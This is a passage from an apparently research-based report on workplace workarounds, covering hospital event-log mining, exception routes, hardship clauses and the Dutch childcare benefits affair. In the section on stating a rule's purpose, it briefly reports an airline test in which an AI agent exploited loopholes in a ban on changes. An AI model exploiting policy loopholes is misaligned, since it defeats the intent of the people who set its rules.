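The media company's experience covers only the last step. It replaced its checklists, spreadsheets and emails with a workflow system, which would not start without a user ID. Interns and consultants had none, so staff went back to the old PDF form for them. The system also treated every change to an employee's details alike, so a new surname after a wedding set off the same steps as a new job, including a check of technical equipment. Personnel staff typed the real reason into a comment field to warn their colleagues. The company wanted efficiency and was not trying to eliminate workarounds, but the stricter system still produced new cases that did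 not fit.

### Why managers tolerate workarounds

Managers sometimes tolerate a workaround they could prevent. Röder interviewed 22 people, ten at a hospital and twelve in retail and consulting, about four such workarounds. In one, doctors at the hospital copied patient records onto USB sticks to work on at home or show to colleagues. The hospital could have switched off the USB ports but had not fully done so. One interviewee said he had no authority to stop the head of medicine from using a port. Another expected a senior doctor to object that he would have to write all his research reports at the hospital and would never see his family.

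Röder concluded that managers tolerate a workaround more readily if they expect it to save time or improve the work, and less readily if it exposes the organisation to legal or financial trouble. The hospital became less tolerant when it was treating a celebrity, because a leak would have been far more damaging. An ordinary patient may care just as much about privacy, so a manager who weighs only the organisation's risks will tolerate some workarounds that the people affected would not.

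A weakness in the software made it easier for managers to tolerate workarounds, because if something went wrong they could blame a slow IT department or the system itself, which Röder calls a "scapegoat". The manager gets the benefit of the workaround and an excuse for its risks, and so has little reason to ask for better software.

Röder's explanation is plausible but untested. Eight of the ten people interviewed at the hospital were doctors, who could describe what the workarounds did for them better than they could explain why managers allowed them.

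### How a workaround becomes official

A tolerated workaround can spread until it is the normal way of working. Wolf and colleagues used 23 interviews to trace nine workarounds at the media company, an auditing firm and a university. Employees copied a workaround when a colleague told them about it or when they noticed signs of it in work they received. For the organisation to adopt it officially, someone also needed the authority to assess it.

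Both companies had such people, who weighed the costs and benefits of a workaround before approving it. Sometimes they removed its cause instead. The media company began a redesign after the confusion over "leavers" led to several workarounds. Nobody had set in advance how many workarounds would justify a redesign, and managers acted when they felt that one would be more effective than waiting.

The auditing firm used software to match clients' revenue figures with invoices and delivery notes, but it matched only 80% to 90% of them. Staff could not correct its errors within the software, so they edited the spreadsheet it produced. This workaround was serious even by itself, because the auditors then relied on the edited spreadsheet.

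At the university, nobody managed the whole process of planning courses and rooms. Professors' assistants kept their own spreadsheets, and the central room office used a physical planning board because its software allowed double bookings. None of these practices became official. Comparing the university with the two large companies suggests that someone has to be responsible for the whole process, but the university differs from them in many other ways, so three cases cannot establish this.

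Employees also have to be willing to reveal what they do. One employee at the media company kept a workaround secret for fear that superiors would treat it as misconduct, so managers could not have adopted it, however good it was.

### Finding workarounds in event logs

An organisation can look for workarounds without waiting for staff to mention them. Many computer systems keep an event log, which records each action, its time, the case it belongs to and often who did it. "Process mining" means analysing these logs to reconstruct how people did their work.

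Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, first identified 51 workarounds through interviews and observation at five Dutch healthcare organisations. At a sixth, a hospital that admits about 40,000 patients a year, they worked with a nurse, a policy officer and computer specialists to choose eight that might show up in its data. They compared the hospital's logs with its handbook of agreed procedures, then asked nurses to explain the findings. The table gives one example of each of the four kinds of sign they searched for.

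| Sign | Agreed procedure | What the log contains | Nurses' explanation | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Screen patients for malnutrition after admission | Screening after arrival but before admission | It saves time on the ward | Make early screening official |
| Time | Measure vital signs before 9 a.m. and enter them at once | Measurement before 9, entry after 9 | Time pressure and too few portable computers | More computers, or different times |
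| Data | Call a dietician if the malnutrition score is 3 or more | A dietician's visit after a score below 3 | The score misses some patients, such as those who need tube feeding | Add other clinical factors |
| Role | Nurses place one-time drug orders only in emergencies | One-time orders make up an unusually large share of a ward's orders | The doctor is absent or unwilling to enter the order | Help and remind doctors to prescribe |

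The nurses' explanations are more useful than the deviations alone. The dietician's visits, for instance, pointed to a gap in the proxy, since a patient who cannot swallow may need a dietician whatever the score. Calling one probably should not count as a workaround, because the nurse entered a true score and the system allowed the appointment.

Ignoring workarounds can also make an organisation's statistics wrong. Suppose nurses screen 70 of 100 patients after admission, 25 before admission and five not at all. A manager who counts only screenings after admission will report 70% compliance, although 95% of patients were screened.

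For the first three rows of the table, an analyst can identify individual cases from the log. This is harder with the drug orders, because a single nurse's order for morphine at 4:42 p.m. looks exactly like one placed in a real emergency. Only an unusually high total for the ward suggests that some of the orders are false, and, as with bunching at a cut-off, the analyst cannot tell which ones.

Beerepoot and colleagues showed that logs can reveal different kinds of workarounds, but they did not measure how many of the flagged cases were false alarms. They also chose workarounds that seemed feasible to find, so eight out of 51 is not a detection rate. They report that Outmazgin and Soffer, who studied purchasing and intake processes, distinguished six general types of workaround and considered four of them detectable. A log cannot reveal a workaround that produces the same entries as the proper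 procedure, as when a nurse scans a spare barcode.

To search for workarounds that nobody has described, analysts can also rank cases by their distance from the average. If patients spend four hours in a department on average, with a standard deviation of two hours, a recorded stay of 72 hours is 34 standard deviations above the average. The cause might be a workaround, a very ill patient or a clerk who forgot to record the discharge, and only somebody who knows the department can tell which. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context*, a case study of a medium-sized company, likewise concluded that people still had to interpret the results. The company's incomplete description of its procedures was another obstacle, because an analyst cannot find departures from a procedure that nobody has written down.

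Once analysts have defined a sign of a workaround, they can follow it over long periods. In *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, Van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024) tracked ten workarounds through 13 years of data from a teaching hospital. This would hardly be possible with interviews.

### When the finding leads to punishment

The same methods can catch misconduct. *Using process mining to detect workarounds*, a thesis based on a hospital case study, describes how analysts repeatedly filtered out patterns of legitimate work until suspicious uses of patient records stood out. The hospital could then identify and punish staff who had opened records unlawfully. The thesis recommends using the harmless cases to improve the process, which also makes the malicious ones easier to detect.

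A hospital that punished every deviation would lose that advantage. Fluxicon's *Privacy, Security and Ethics in Process Mining* (2017) warns that people will hide what they do if managers blame them for mistakes. This is practical advice rather than a research finding, but the case of the frightened employee at the media company is consistent with it.

Punishing nurses who enter vital signs late would take away their way of coping with the shortage of computers without supplying any more computers. They might start entering plausible figures before 9 a.m. and measuring the patients afterwards, which would be more dangerous but look perfect in the log. The log already depends partly on their honesty, because they type in the time of measurement themselves. They also have less reason to explain a deviation to an analyst if the explanation may end up in a disciplinary file. An organisation can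 reduce these problems by announcing in advance which acts it will punish, such as reading the file of a patient one is not treating, and by using what it learns about other deviations only to change procedures.

### Designing an exception route

Designers can foresee some misfit cases before a system is in use. Alter (2015), in *A Workaround Design System for Anticipating, Designing, and/or Preventing Workarounds*, proposes that they list the obstacles staff are likely to meet, imagine how staff would get round each one, evaluate those workarounds and adjust the design. The media company could have asked what its personnel staff would do about an intern with no user ID. Alter describes a software tool for this, but he had yet to build and test it. He also accepts that nobody can anticipate every workaround, so staff still need an exception route, a way to send a misfit case to someone with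 authority to decide it differently.

**Authority and a deadline.** Nurses at the Dutch hospital were supposed to ask a doctor to order non-emergency drugs, but they used the emergency procedure because the doctor was at home, in the operating theatre or unwilling to enter the prescription. An exception route therefore needs a deputy and a time limit as well as a person in charge. The time limit should depend on how long an answer would still be useful. The couple with the Sunday wedding needed one before the licence office closed for the holiday. The organisation also has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. The nurses' explanations are good evidence that an unavailable decision-maker leads to workarounds, but they do not prove that a deadline would solve the problem.

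*A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-Enabled Business Processes* (Röder, Wiesche and Schermann, 2014) describes hospital software that asked doctors why they were opening a patient's record. On ward rounds and at admissions, doctors left the field blank, typed meaningless characters, copied a reason from another record or wrote something like "important". They gave a real reason when they were working on another ward or opening the record of someone who was not their usual patient. This suggests asking for a reason only when a case is unusual. Somebody then has to read the answers and change the rule when the same good reason keeps appearing. The improvement on the London ward where senior nurses tried to fix the problems with scanning is encouraging, although public praise for scanning may explain it instead.

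Stating a rule's purpose makes exceptions easier to judge. A clerk who reads "no discount above 10% on new goods" has to guess whether the owner meant to include dented goods. The guess is easier if the rule continues "because undamaged stock will sell at full price", and the person who reviews the exception can use the same reason to judge it. In the airline test, an AI agent stopped using loopholes once the policy stated what the ban on changes was meant to prevent, though this is evidence about only one model. A stated purpose could also help a clerk who wants to favour a friend write a more convincing excuse.

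**Hard enforcement for simple rules.** Software that blocks an action works best when the rule has few conditions and the records show whether they are met. A shop can safely block changes to an order it has already delivered. The airline's rules were more complicated, and the agent completed far fewer permitted changes with coded checks. People who did not fit the media company's compulsory user ID ended up outside the system, where the company had less control over them than before. For complicated rules, a warning and a recorded override may give the company more control than a block.

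### Hardship clauses and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

In public law, a hardship clause lets an authority depart from a rule when applying it strictly would harm someone out of proportion to what the rule achieves. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act has one for policy rules, the guidelines that authorities write for themselves. An authority must follow its policy rule unless special circumstances would make the consequences for someone disproportionate to the rule's purpose. The clause does not let officials set aside an act of parliament, such as the one at the center of the childcare benefits affair.

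The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. For years, if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, the administration could reclaim the entire benefit. In an invented example, childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €9,000, and a mother can prove that she paid €700 of her €1,000 share. A proportional rule would give her 90% of the €9,700 she can show the provider received, or €8,730, and she would repay €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would repay €9,000.

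Enforcement also tightened during the affair. In 2013 the Dutch press reported that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to register briefly at Dutch addresses and claim benefits. Politicians demanded tougher action, and the tax administration set up a team to pursue organised fraud. The team investigated many parents who had done nothing wrong or had made small administrative mistakes. The harsh recovery rule already existed, but more families now came under suspicion and had to provide the proof it required.

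The benefits law had no general hardship clause. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed a proportional approach. A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the treatment of these parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the courts as well as the administration. The government resigned in January 2021, and compensation has cost the state billions of euros.

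Software was only part of the cause. The administration used a risk model, which considered whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, to choose which claims to check, but the demand for full repayment came from the law and from how officials and judges read it. The missing clause was not the whole explanation either, since the court eventually found room for proportionality in much the same text. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the administration's own lawyers, warned in writing that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice. Parliament added hardship provisions in 2020. Had these existed earlier, officials would have had a clear power to help the families, though they would still have had to decide to use it.

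### Whether people will game the exceptions

A common objection to exception routes is that people will use them for cases they were not meant for, and the hospital studies support this. Nurses placed emergency drug orders when there was no emergency. At Röder's hospital, administrators had provided a standard password for emergencies, and staff used it when they worked on another ward or had an intern to train.

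Staff stretched the limits of both routes, but the hospital could investigate and repair only the drug-order procedure, because it kept a usable record. Each order names the ward, so the hospital could see which wards used the procedure unusually often and ask why, whereas a shared password conceals who used it. Refusing all exceptions does not prevent such gaps, because the clerk with no override key enters "used" and leaves no record of the dent.

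An exception route can also be worth having even if some people game it. Suppose the appliance shop receives 60 genuine requests a year to discount a dented refrigerator, and a reviewer approves 54 of them. The shop gains £150 from each approval, or £8,100 in total. Each review costs £5, so reviewing all 60 requests costs £300 and leaves £7,800. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly approves a quarter of false requests, at a loss of £100 each. Each false request then costs the shop an average of £30, made up of £25 for wrong approvals and £5 for the review. The route would pay for itself until the shop received 260 false requests a year, more than four for every genuine one.

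The shop can raise that number by asking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a delivery driver's note of the damage, and by inspecting a random sample of the refrigerators before they leave. It also has to watch for customers who dent the refrigerator themselves, since a photograph would not expose them. A wrong approval or a late refusal of an emergency drug order can injure a patient, so the hospital cannot add up gains and losses in pounds. It can let the nurse act at once and have a doctor review the order the next day, which keeps the exception available for real emergencies and makes routine use easy to spot.
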